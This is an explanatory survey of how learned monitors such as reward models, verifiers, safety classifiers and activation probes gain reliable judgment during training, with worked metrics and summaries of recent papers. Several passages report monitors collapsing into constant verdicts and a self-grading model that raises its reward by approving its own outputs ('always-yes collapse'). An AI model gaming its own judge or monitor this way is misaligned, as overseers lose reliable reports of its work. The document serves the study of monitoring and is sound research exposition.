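# When a learned monitor becomes trustworthy during training

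## What learned monitors do and how their judgment is measured

A learned monitor is a model trained to score or label another model's inputs, outputs, or internal states. Developers use monitors to pick the best of several answers, catch harmful requests, and supply the reward for training other models. A monitor's judgment changes during training, so whoever deploys it has to decide when that judgment is good enough.

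An early case is OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which used grade-school maths problems of two to eight steps. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions. They then had it write 100 solutions to each problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, on those marks. On a new problem, the generator writes 100 candidates and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With models of 6 billion parameters, this did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion that answered once.

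Training a verifier means making many small adjustments to its parameters, and engineers periodically save a copy, called a checkpoint. Someone must choose which checkpoint scores the 100 candidates, and the last is not always the best. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to give one score per finished solution, it soon began to overfit, meaning that it fit its training examples more and more closely without a comparable improvement on new problems. A version that gave a score after every token (a word or piece of a word) was still improving late in training.

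### Four kinds of monitor

A reward model gives a response a single number. Its training data are usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard method from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Suppose each response has a hidden strength p, and response A beats response B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e to the power r, so that r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by the first term. The result is

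P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two responses score the same, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, which is a problem for anyone who wants an alarm to go off at 3, though it hardly matters for choosing between two answers.

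Preferences can come from public votes as well as from hired annotators. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. As is usual for preference models, they replaced a language model's last layer with one that turns its internal state at the final token into a score.

A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. The common kind outputs a probability v that it is, and learns from single labelled solutions instead of pairs:

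loss = −log v if the solution is correct, and −log(1 − v) if it is incorrect.

This loss is binary cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes. The loss on a wrong solution is 0.92 if the monitor gives it a score of 0.6, and rises to 4.6 if the score is 0.99. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that the choice made a negligible difference. The label usually depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. Process reward models, which Lambert treats as a separate type, avoid this by learning from a label on each step.

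Some verifiers write out their verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the score is the average probability over 32 sampled checks. In one example problem, two streaming services that cost $10 each are bundled at 20% off. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. An ordinary scoring verifier gave this wrong solution 0.999, while the verifier with written checks gave it 0.0015.

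Written checks take computing time, though. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that, given the same amount of compute, scoring verifiers were more practical than written ones under realistic budgets. Written verification has still spread well beyond maths. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies it to long agent runs involving tools, code and robotics, and improves selection by using a finer scale of scores, repeating the evaluation and splitting the criteria.

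Classifiers sort text into categories, typically harmful and harmless. They can use the verifier's loss with "harmful" in place of "correct", so most of what follows applies to them unchanged.

A probe is a small classifier that does the same sort of job by reading another model's activations, the numbers that model computes on its way to an output. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations at one layer over the last eight tokens of each prompt, which gives a vector x of several thousand numbers. The probe's score is w·x + b, a weighted sum plus an offset. Logistic regression on 450 labelled prompts sets the weights w and the offset b. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the score shows which side of it a prompt lies on and how far away. Moving parallel to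 the boundary doesn't change the score. Probes can also be trained with other losses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a hinge loss, which penalizes only examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

### Measuring judgment on 100 cases

Suppose a verifier has scored 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct and 10 are incorrect. This invented example uses only three different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

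| Verifier's score | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 54 | 1 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| 0.40 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the verifier flags every solution that scores below 0.5, it flags 6 of the 10 incorrect solutions, a detection rate of 60%, and 9 of the 90 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 87%.

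A rule that labels every solution "correct", whatever it contains, would be 90% accurate, three points better than the verifier, because nine in ten of these solutions are correct. Accuracy depends on the base rate, meaning how common each class is among the cases. On a test set split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions, the same rule would score 50%.

Two other measures remove this advantage. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of right verdicts in each class. The verifier gets (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%, and the constant rule gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. (Where a high score means danger, as with a classifier for harmful text, the harmful cases take the place of the correct ones.) The table contains 90 × 10 = 900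 such pairs. The correct solution scores higher in 648 of them and ties in 189, so the AUROC is (648 + 94.5) / 900 = 0.825. Under the constant rule every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

| Measure | Verifier, flagging below 0.5 | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 50% |
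| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.5 |

A real verifier can score close to the invented one. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.8067 over 105,840 scored samples. Those samples come from only 210 questions, however, and pooling questions can inflate a verifier's AUROC. A verifier that gives high scores to all answers on easy questions and low scores to all answers on hard ones will separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well overall, even if it cannot tell two answers to the same question apart. On a set of software-repair tasks, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within a task. That gap is modest, but the within-task figure is the relevant one for choosing among candidate solutions to a single task.

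AUROC and balanced accuracy measure discrimination, whereas calibration is how well the scores, read as probabilities, match what happens. Of the solutions that the invented verifier scored 0.80, 90% were correct, and of those it scored 0.40, 60% were, so the scores are too low. A gap like this can easily arise in practice. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, train their scoring verifiers on an even mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and verifiers trained this way will tend to give probabilities that are too low where most answers are right. The average gap between score and outcome in the table, weighted by the number of cases, is just under 8 percentage points. Relabelling the three scores as 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60 would almost close it without changing the AUROC, because the order of the solutions would stay the same. But the old rule of flagging everything below 0.5 would then flag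 nothing, since the lowest score would be 0.60.

### Three uses, and the errors that hurt each

In ranking, also called best-of-N, a monitor chooses among candidates, as in the maths case. The harmful error is giving a wrong answer a very high score. Giving a correct answer a low score does little harm as long as another correct answer ranks first, and scoring every candidate too low by the same amount does no harm.

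More candidates will not rescue a poor verifier. Iyengar works this out for a system that picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts. Let the generator be right with probability p on some problem, and let the verifier accept correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. However many candidates the generator writes, the chance of handing in a correct one cannot exceed

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

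With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the ceiling is 66%, and ten candidates are enough to come within half a percentage point of it. If the system instead picks the highest-scoring candidate, the ceiling is the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which an AUROC for the whole range does not measure. Adding more judges may not help either, because their mistakes overlap. On one maths benchmark, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding candidates can even lower performance. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores far too highly.

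Calibration matters for ranking when the system also uses the scores to decide when to stop. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) halt generation as soon as any candidate's score passes a set threshold. If the scores are too high, the system stops early on a wrong answer. With a verifier designed for better calibration, they matched the accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time.

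A monitor that raises alarms judges each case separately instead of comparing candidates, so it needs a threshold, and both misses and false alarms matter. The share of its alarms that are real depends on the base rate. In the invented table, 6 of the 15 flagged solutions are incorrect, or 40%. If the same detection rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10% applied to 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the monitor would catch 6 harmful requests and flag 999 harmless ones. Only 0.6% of the alarms would be real, although the monitor would discriminate as well as before.

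False alarms matter even more when an alarm automatically triggers action. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that check an answer while the user is receiving it. A single flag blocks everything after it, so the training method heavily penalises any confident false alarm. The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the monitor is run on. Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on one test set, but on another they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

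The third use is as a reward. The monitor scores the outputs of a policy, the model in training, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. If the monitor overrates some outputs, training pushes the policy towards them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even when a reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, the policy can learn extremely slowly if the scores for its likely outputs are too close together. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank two answers in the same order as scores of 0 and 1, but on a comparable scale they give the training algorithm much less to work with. The spread also depends on the policy, since different policies produce different outputs, so a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another.

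Experiments support the distinction between ranking and rewarding. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on those tests. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy, and there benchmark scores predicted policy quality much less well. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because they were derived from a different starting model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a good reward.

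Calling a monitor trustworthy makes little sense without saying for what purpose. Readiness here means having enough evidence to use a particular checkpoint for a stated purpose at a particular threshold, although ranking by top score needs no threshold. The same checkpoint may be ready to rank maths solutions but far from ready to reward the model that writes them.

### Following a monitor through training

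Engineers first see the training loss, the average loss on the examples currently used to adjust the monitor. Validation loss is the same average on examples kept out of training. Training loss that falls while validation loss rises is the classic sign of overfitting. To avoid overfitting, engineers commonly train reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. But eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had two epochs.

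Neither loss measures discrimination directly. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 0.1 between the scores, its loss is 0.64. If the gap widens to 2, the loss drops to 0.13, although the ranking has not changed. A falling loss may therefore reflect larger gaps between scores, better ordering, or both. Cobbe and colleagues found a related mismatch while training their generator. Its loss on test problems soon showed overfitting, yet the share of problems it solved on a single attempt kept rising. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, so the best checkpoint depended on how the generator would be used.

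If an engineer compares twenty checkpoints on the validation examples and keeps the best one, part of its lead is probably luck. An unbiased estimate of its performance requires a held-out test set of cases that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Solutions to the same problem should not be split between the test set and the other data, because the verifier can do better on a problem it has already seen. Tsatsos went further and held out whole types of prompt. He tested his probe on "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" only after training it on other types, so that it could not simply have learned how to treat the word "kill". The number of test cases needed to justify a threshold is a separate calculation.

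These measures can be used to track when a monitor's discrimination appears during training. It can improve unevenly. Wang and colleagues saw the loss of their largest reward model drop suddenly after about 12.6 million examples. A monitor can also discriminate for the wrong reason. It can reach a high AUROC on familiar data by relying on a shortcut, a feature such as length or style that accompanies correct answers without making them correct. Cobbe and colleagues suspected this of their own verifiers. A verifier much smaller than the generator still worked remarkably well, which they took as a hint that it "may often be relying on relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking the solutions thoroughly.

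## Sudden gains in reward models and verifiers

A monitor's performance can jump as its training set grows, as training proceeds, or as the model gets larger. Jumps with data or model size show up only when comparing many trained monitors, and they affect how many labels to buy and how large a model to start from. A jump during training happens within a single run and affects which checkpoint to keep.

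Reward models commonly train for one epoch, so the number of training steps and the number of examples seen increase together. The learning curve therefore cannot show which of the two caused an improvement. Separating their effects requires another experiment, such as training with repeated passes over a small dataset.

### How much data before anything happens

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran that experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, although their main result is a law for how true quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle, whose scores they treated as correct. It scored both responses in each pair, and they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation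 and trained smaller reward models on varying amounts of the rest.

The reward models, at every size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, barely improved on chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means few training steps, so the models may have just needed more steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by making four passes over the same data instead of one, and the oracle's rating of the resulting outputs did not change. One pass over four times as much data, which takes the same number of steps, did substantially better. So in this setting, the number of different comparisons was what limited performance.

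More surprisingly, large models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to start improving. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. The figure of 2,000 also shouldn't be generalised far, because human annotators, unlike the oracle in this study, contradict themselves, and noisier labels would probably raise the threshold.

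Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier in verifiers for maths problems. With few training problems, a fine-tuned model answering once outperformed a verifier choosing among 100 generated solutions, but with enough problems the verifier did much better. They attribute the verifier's poor results on small datasets to overfitting, where it memorises the correct answers faster than it learns what correct reasoning looks like.

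The way they built the training set makes this plausible. With 500 problems and 100 solutions to each, the verifier trains on 50,000 labelled solutions but has only 500 right answers to memorize. A verifier that memorizes them can label every training solution without learning anything useful for a new problem. More solutions per problem would not fix this, much as more passes did not help Gao and colleagues.

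A second experiment fits the same explanation. The verifier that gave a score after every token learned more slowly at first than the one that scored only finished solutions, but ended up better, so a comparison early in training would have favoured the wrong design. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring after every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising the final answer. This remains a hypothesis, since they compared how well the verifiers performed and not what each had memorised.

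### Breaks between model sizes

Cobbe and colleagues also noticed that their verifiers with 175 billion parameters "take off" earlier than those with 6 billion, needing fewer training problems to overtake the fine-tuned model. The evidence for this is weak, because the 175-billion verifier results come from a single run, while the other curves average three. Each verifier also judged solutions from a generator of its own size, so the larger verifier had better solutions to choose from. When the researchers varied the two sizes separately, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the verifier. The earlier take-off may therefore be due as much to the better solutions as to the larger verifier.

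Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. On their own comparisons of how helpful two replies were, accuracy rose smoothly. For a model with P parameters and D comparisons, it roughly followed

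accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model adds half a point.

The curves looked very different on a dataset of people's choices between summaries, where the models' behaviour changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues mention as a possible reason that a model with 6 billion parameters generated the data. If that is the cause, the break depends on the monitor's size relative to the model it judges, and would move if a model of a different size had generated the data. Only about two of the seven monitor sizes fall inside that range, so it is also hard to tell a break from a steep slope.

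Wang and colleagues trained reward models on votes from StackExchange and found that the effect of model size depends on the kind of test. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on twelve test sets as the training data grew to 15 million pairs.

| Kind of test | What the monitor must do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question | Loss falls steadily at all three sizes |
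| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in maths, code, science and instruction-following | No generalisation at 1.5 billion; mixed at 7 billion; steady improvement at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Agree with the preferences of crowd workers, experts or GPT-4 | No clear improvement at any size |

Wang and colleagues call the objective result emergent, although the larger model improves steadily with more data rather than jumping in accuracy at some critical size. A team that ran a pilot study at 1.5 billion parameters would have concluded that a monitor learns nothing about maths or code from forum votes. At 7 billion, the loss on some of the harder tests even went up with training.

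Style partly explains the flat subjective results. During training, the reward models came to rely less on length and formatting, while crowd workers and GPT-4 still favoured longer or more heavily formatted responses. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still did not help.

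Very small reward models can fail to learn. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that they performed close to chance, and excluded both from their fits.

### A sudden drop in one long run

The clearest jump within a single run is the sudden drop in training loss that Wang and colleagues saw in their 72-billion-parameter model after about 12.6 million pairs. At 10,000 pairs per step, this was around step 1,260 of 1,536. The gradient, which determines how strongly each step changes the parameters, spiked at the same time and then quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way of representing preferences.

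Memorisation can't explain the drop in loss, because the run was a single epoch with no repeated pairs. But a lower loss on new StackExchange pairs doesn't necessarily mean the model ranks answers better, since wider gaps between scores can also lower the loss. Even if its ranking of StackExchange answers did improve, the improvement might not carry over to other material.

Running checkpoints from just before and just after the drop on the held-out tests would be the direct way to settle this, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their test-loss curves are plotted over doublings of the training data, and the stretch from 12.6 million pairs to the end covers only about a quarter of a doubling. They also fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model from checkpoints at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and later checkpoints generally gave better results. However, the last two checkpoints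 are 5 million pairs apart, so any difference between them could reflect ordinary progress as well as the drop, and the substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million.

The "epiphany" is a real event in the training loss, but there is only weak evidence that it made the monitor a better judge. Wang and colleagues also used checkpoints to choose the best of 256 responses on the chat benchmark Arena Hard. Performance improved until about 10 million pairs, before the drop in loss. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the best checkpoint of the 72-billion-parameter model came at only 0.6 million pairs.

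A slower change in the same training runs was clearly useful. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the reward model got 82% of pairs right when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose gradually. An overall average would have hidden this difference. For example, if voters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the early average would be 72%.

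Jumps can also make a monitor temporarily worse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that learn from graded judgments, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and learn thresholds that divide the difference between two scores into grades. Under moderate regularisation (a penalty that restrains the parameters), the thresholds moved in jumps with stable periods between them. During the jumps, the model's weights became less stable and its predictions less reliable, so checkpoints saved then are poor ones to deploy. A jump in the thresholds alone, though, changes how score differences translate into grades, not which response ranks higher.

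### Escaping a constant answer

Some monitors begin by giving every case the same verdict, and start to discriminate only later. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, saw this when they trained models to judge their own answers. They took base versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them on competition maths problems. In each response the model works through the problem, gives an answer, and then declares that answer correct or incorrect. A program checks both the answer and the verdict against the known solution, and pays a reward:

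| Answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Early in training, the models almost always judged their own answers "correct", so their verdicts became more accurate as their answers did. Later, verdict accuracy began to rise faster than answer accuracy, which means the models had begun to catch some of their own mistakes.

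Pan and colleagues explain this in two stages. At first the verdicts are "free-riding" on the improving answers, because always saying "correct" earns more reward as more answers are correct. Once the answers stop improving quickly, this brings no further gains, and the model has to learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones to earn more. This explanation can be checked against the rewards.

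Start with plain accuracy. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and s the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's accuracy is pt + (1 − p)s, while a judge that always says "correct" scores p. Discriminating therefore wins when

(1 − p)s > p(1 − t).

The left side is the wrong answers the judge rejects, and the right side is the correct answers it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects 30 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, so it is more accurate than labeling every answer "correct". If 90 are correct, it rejects 6 wrong answers and 9 correct ones, so labeling every answer "correct" would be more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when about 86% of answers are correct. If fewer than about 31% are correct, labeling every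 answer "incorrect" is more accurate than using this judge.

The rewards used by Pan and colleagues shift the balance. Catching a wrong answer earns 0.25, but rejecting a right one costs 0.5. The expected reward is

p(0.5 + 0.5t) + 0.25(1 − p)s,

and always saying "correct" earns p. Discriminating now wins only when

(1 − p)s > 2p(1 − t),

so catching mistakes has to bring in twice as much as before. A model that could estimate the chance that a particular answer is right should call it incorrect only when that chance is below one third, instead of one half. The same judge as above would earn the following:

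| Share of answers right | Always "correct" | Judge (t = 0.9, s = 0.6) | Always "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.275 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.425 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.475 |

The judge's advantage over always answering "correct" shrinks as the answers improve, from 0.13 when 10% of them are right to 0.01 when 70% are. This advantage doesn't depend on how fast the answers are improving, so the plateau creates no new incentive to discriminate. The incentive was there from the beginning, and it was stronger then. While fewer than a third of the answers were right, even always answering "incorrect" would have scored higher than always answering "correct".

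Fine-tuning before the main training partly explains why the models took so long, at least for the two smaller ones. They had trouble producing the required format, so Pan and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 5,000 correct responses from the 7-billion-parameter model. The proper verdict on a correct response is "correct", so these examples presumably taught them to write that. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same tendency without this fine-tuning, so it can't be the whole explanation.

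A lack of useful samples may have mattered more. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it cannot reinforce a verdict that the model never gives. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a similar change in behaviour in artificial games, where a model had to learn to switch after its own failures. Whether the model learned this depended on how many groups of sampled attempts contained a success with the new behaviour.

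Applied to self-verification, this would produce a delay followed by a fast rise, even without a plateau. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and it flags one in a thousand of those. Pan and colleagues used about 1,024 responses per update, so the model would produce about one useful example every two updates. Once it flags one wrong answer in a hundred, there would be about five per update, and each would make the next more likely. But the games were much simpler than maths, and the study tested only one kind of switch and one family of training methods.

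The plateau could still contribute in another way. A model that always says "correct" gains a full point by turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.25 by catching the mistake. While answers are improving quickly, their correctness may therefore account for most of the differences in reward and dominate the updates. This wouldn't apply to the hardest problems, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and only one is labelled "incorrect", that response is reinforced exactly as strongly as a lone right answer would be.

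An experiment could settle the matter by holding the model's problem-solving ability fixed and measuring when it starts to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) provides the closest existing evidence. It trained the same three base models on the same problems, with verification as a separate task with its own reward. Both rewards rose steadily, and verification generally rose faster, so verification could evidently improve before problem-solving leveled off. However, some of the rise in verification reward may be due to a change in the models' default verdict, which is also a problem for the headline results.

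### Checking the scores against a constant verdict

In Pan and colleagues' tests after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correctly 91.7% of the time on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, compared with 21.9% for the untrained base model. But only 4.6% of the trained model's answers were right, so if the measure is plain accuracy, a judge that always wrote "incorrect" would have scored 95.4%.

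The figures fit that reading. With eight responses to each of 30 problems, there are 240 verdicts. The model gave 11 right answers and 220 right verdicts, while "always incorrect" would have got 229. The same comparison for all five test sets, using the better of the two constant verdicts each time, gives this:

| Test set | 1.5-billion model | Best constant | 7-billion model | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
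| MATH500 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 81.9% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 83.1% | 69.4% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 91.7% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Minerva | 61.4% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

On three test sets, both models do better than a baseline that always gives the same verdict, but on AIME and Minerva they do worse. The 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern.

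A judge that is less accurate than a constant verdict may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model made 20 wrong verdicts, for a reported accuracy of 91.7%. Its balanced accuracy could be as high as 96%, if it accepted all 11 right answers, or as low as 48%, slightly worse than guessing, if it rejected all 11. On MATH500, where right and wrong answers are closer to evenly mixed, the same calculation gives a range of 78% to 83%, which shows that the model has learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on that benchmark.

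The Minerva results suggest the opposite. Only 18.7% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were right, so rejecting right answers can account for at most half of its errors in judging them. The model must also have accepted at least a quarter of its wrong answers.

The averages are misleading for the same reason. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across the five sets rose from 20.2% before training to 79.8% after, but always answering "incorrect" would have averaged 73.4%. Much of the gain could come from a change in the model's default verdict, since a comparable model trained only to solve problems scored 5.0% on AIME, close to what always answering "correct" would score.

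In Pan and colleagues' results, the average verification score falls with model size, from 79.8% to 77.0% to 73.7%, although they say that larger models consistently score higher. The score rises with each increase in size only on MATH500. Larger models aren't necessarily worse verifiers, because they also give more right answers, which lowers the score for labeling every answer "incorrect". The largest model beats that baseline by the most, 18 points, compared with 6 for the smallest.

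The gap between the accuracy of a model's verdicts and the accuracy of its answers narrows as models grow. Pan and colleagues suggest that larger models have some ability to verify from their original training, and so need less explicit practice. But most of the narrowing in the final MATH500 results arises because models with more accurate answers have less room for a gap. If a model gets 77% of its answers right, its verdicts can be at most 23 points more accurate, compared with 43 points for a model that gets 57% right. The three models' gaps are 56%, 54% and 48% of the maximum possible, so the change with size is small.

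### Falling back into a constant answer

A monitor can also get worse during training and end up giving every input the same verdict. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to write a critique of a maths solution and finish with "True" or "False". When most of the training solutions were wrong, reinforcement learning tended to produce a verifier that labelled them all "False". If three quarters of the solutions are wrong, a verifier that does this scores 75% without reading any of them. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also found that the base model had to learn to write critiques from examples first, because reinforcement learning alone did little for a model that lacked the skill.

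The mix of labels is one cause, and the variety of the solutions may be another. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a model learned without known answers by treating the majority answer among its attempts as correct. When the researchers combined two existing methods for this, the verifier came to reject nearly all answers, correct and incorrect alike. According to the paper, solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the verifier learned far more about what wrong solutions look like. Balanced sampling kept training stable here too.

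A model that grades itself with no outside check can avoid judging accurately even more easily. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this failure as "always-yes collapse". In its setup, a single model writes responses, judges whether they meet a list of requirements, and trains on its own judgments. The model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. Over 400 steps of naive training, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell by roughly 19 points. Here the measured reward can rise while the judge gets worse, whereas in the experiments of Pan and colleagues a wrong verdict was always penalized.

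These failures are easy to see if accuracy on right and wrong answers is reported separately, as Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) did in *Calibrated Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two solutions to the same problem, explain its reasoning, and rate each solution from 0 to 10. Before training, the model rated nearly every solution highly, with ratings concentrated at 10. About half of the solutions were correct whatever their rating, so the ratings gave almost no information about correctness.

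Garg and colleagues then tracked the verifier's accuracy on held-out pairs through training, plotting separate curves according to which of the two solutions were correct. Separate curves would reveal a verifier that always gives the same answer. One that rates every solution highly, for example, would do well when both are correct and fail when both are wrong. The verifier improved gradually in every category, including pairs where both solutions were wrong. However, all 3,634 maths pairs came from only 628 questions, so some held-out questions will also have appeared in training unless the researchers kept each question's pairs together when splitting the data.

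Their reward also shows why a monitor may settle on a different constant. It first converts a rating v into a probability, 0.1 + 0.08v, which ranges from 0.1 for a rating of 0 to 0.9 for a rating of 10. The reward is the logarithm of that probability if the solution is correct, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it is incorrect. When half of the solutions are correct, rating everything 10 gives an average reward of −1.20, while rating everything 5 gives −0.69. Rating every correct solution 10 and every incorrect one 0 gives −0.11. A verifier that cannot tell right from wrong therefore does best by rating everything 5.

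When Garg and colleagues added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5. They took this to mean that the problems were too hard for the response length they allowed, so they doubled the limit, removed the hardest problems, and changed the training settings to encourage more varied outputs. The earlier move from 10 towards 5 would raise the reward by half a point even if the ratings did not distinguish good solutions from bad ones, so anyone watching only the reward could have mistaken it for progress in judging solutions.

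## When the underlying model begins to represent truth

A reward model or verifier usually starts as a language model, and a probe reads a language model's activations without changing the model. A probe can therefore detect truth only if the underlying model already represents it in a form the probe can read. Fine-tuning a whole model can create new representations, but it also starts from what the language model has learned. So it matters when a signal for truth appears during training, and why learning to predict text should produce one.

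Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the guess that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

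### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

To test the idea, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language of four-token sequences, x y x' y'. Here x and x' are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", while y and y' are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from the full list of attributes.

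A model that has memorised every correct attribute still has to settle how much probability to put on its memory when it predicts y'. If it ignores the first fact, it does best to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the whole list. If it checks the first fact, it can put almost all the probability on the correct attribute after a true fact, and spread it evenly after a false one. When the list of attributes is long, checking lowers the average loss on y' by

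H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

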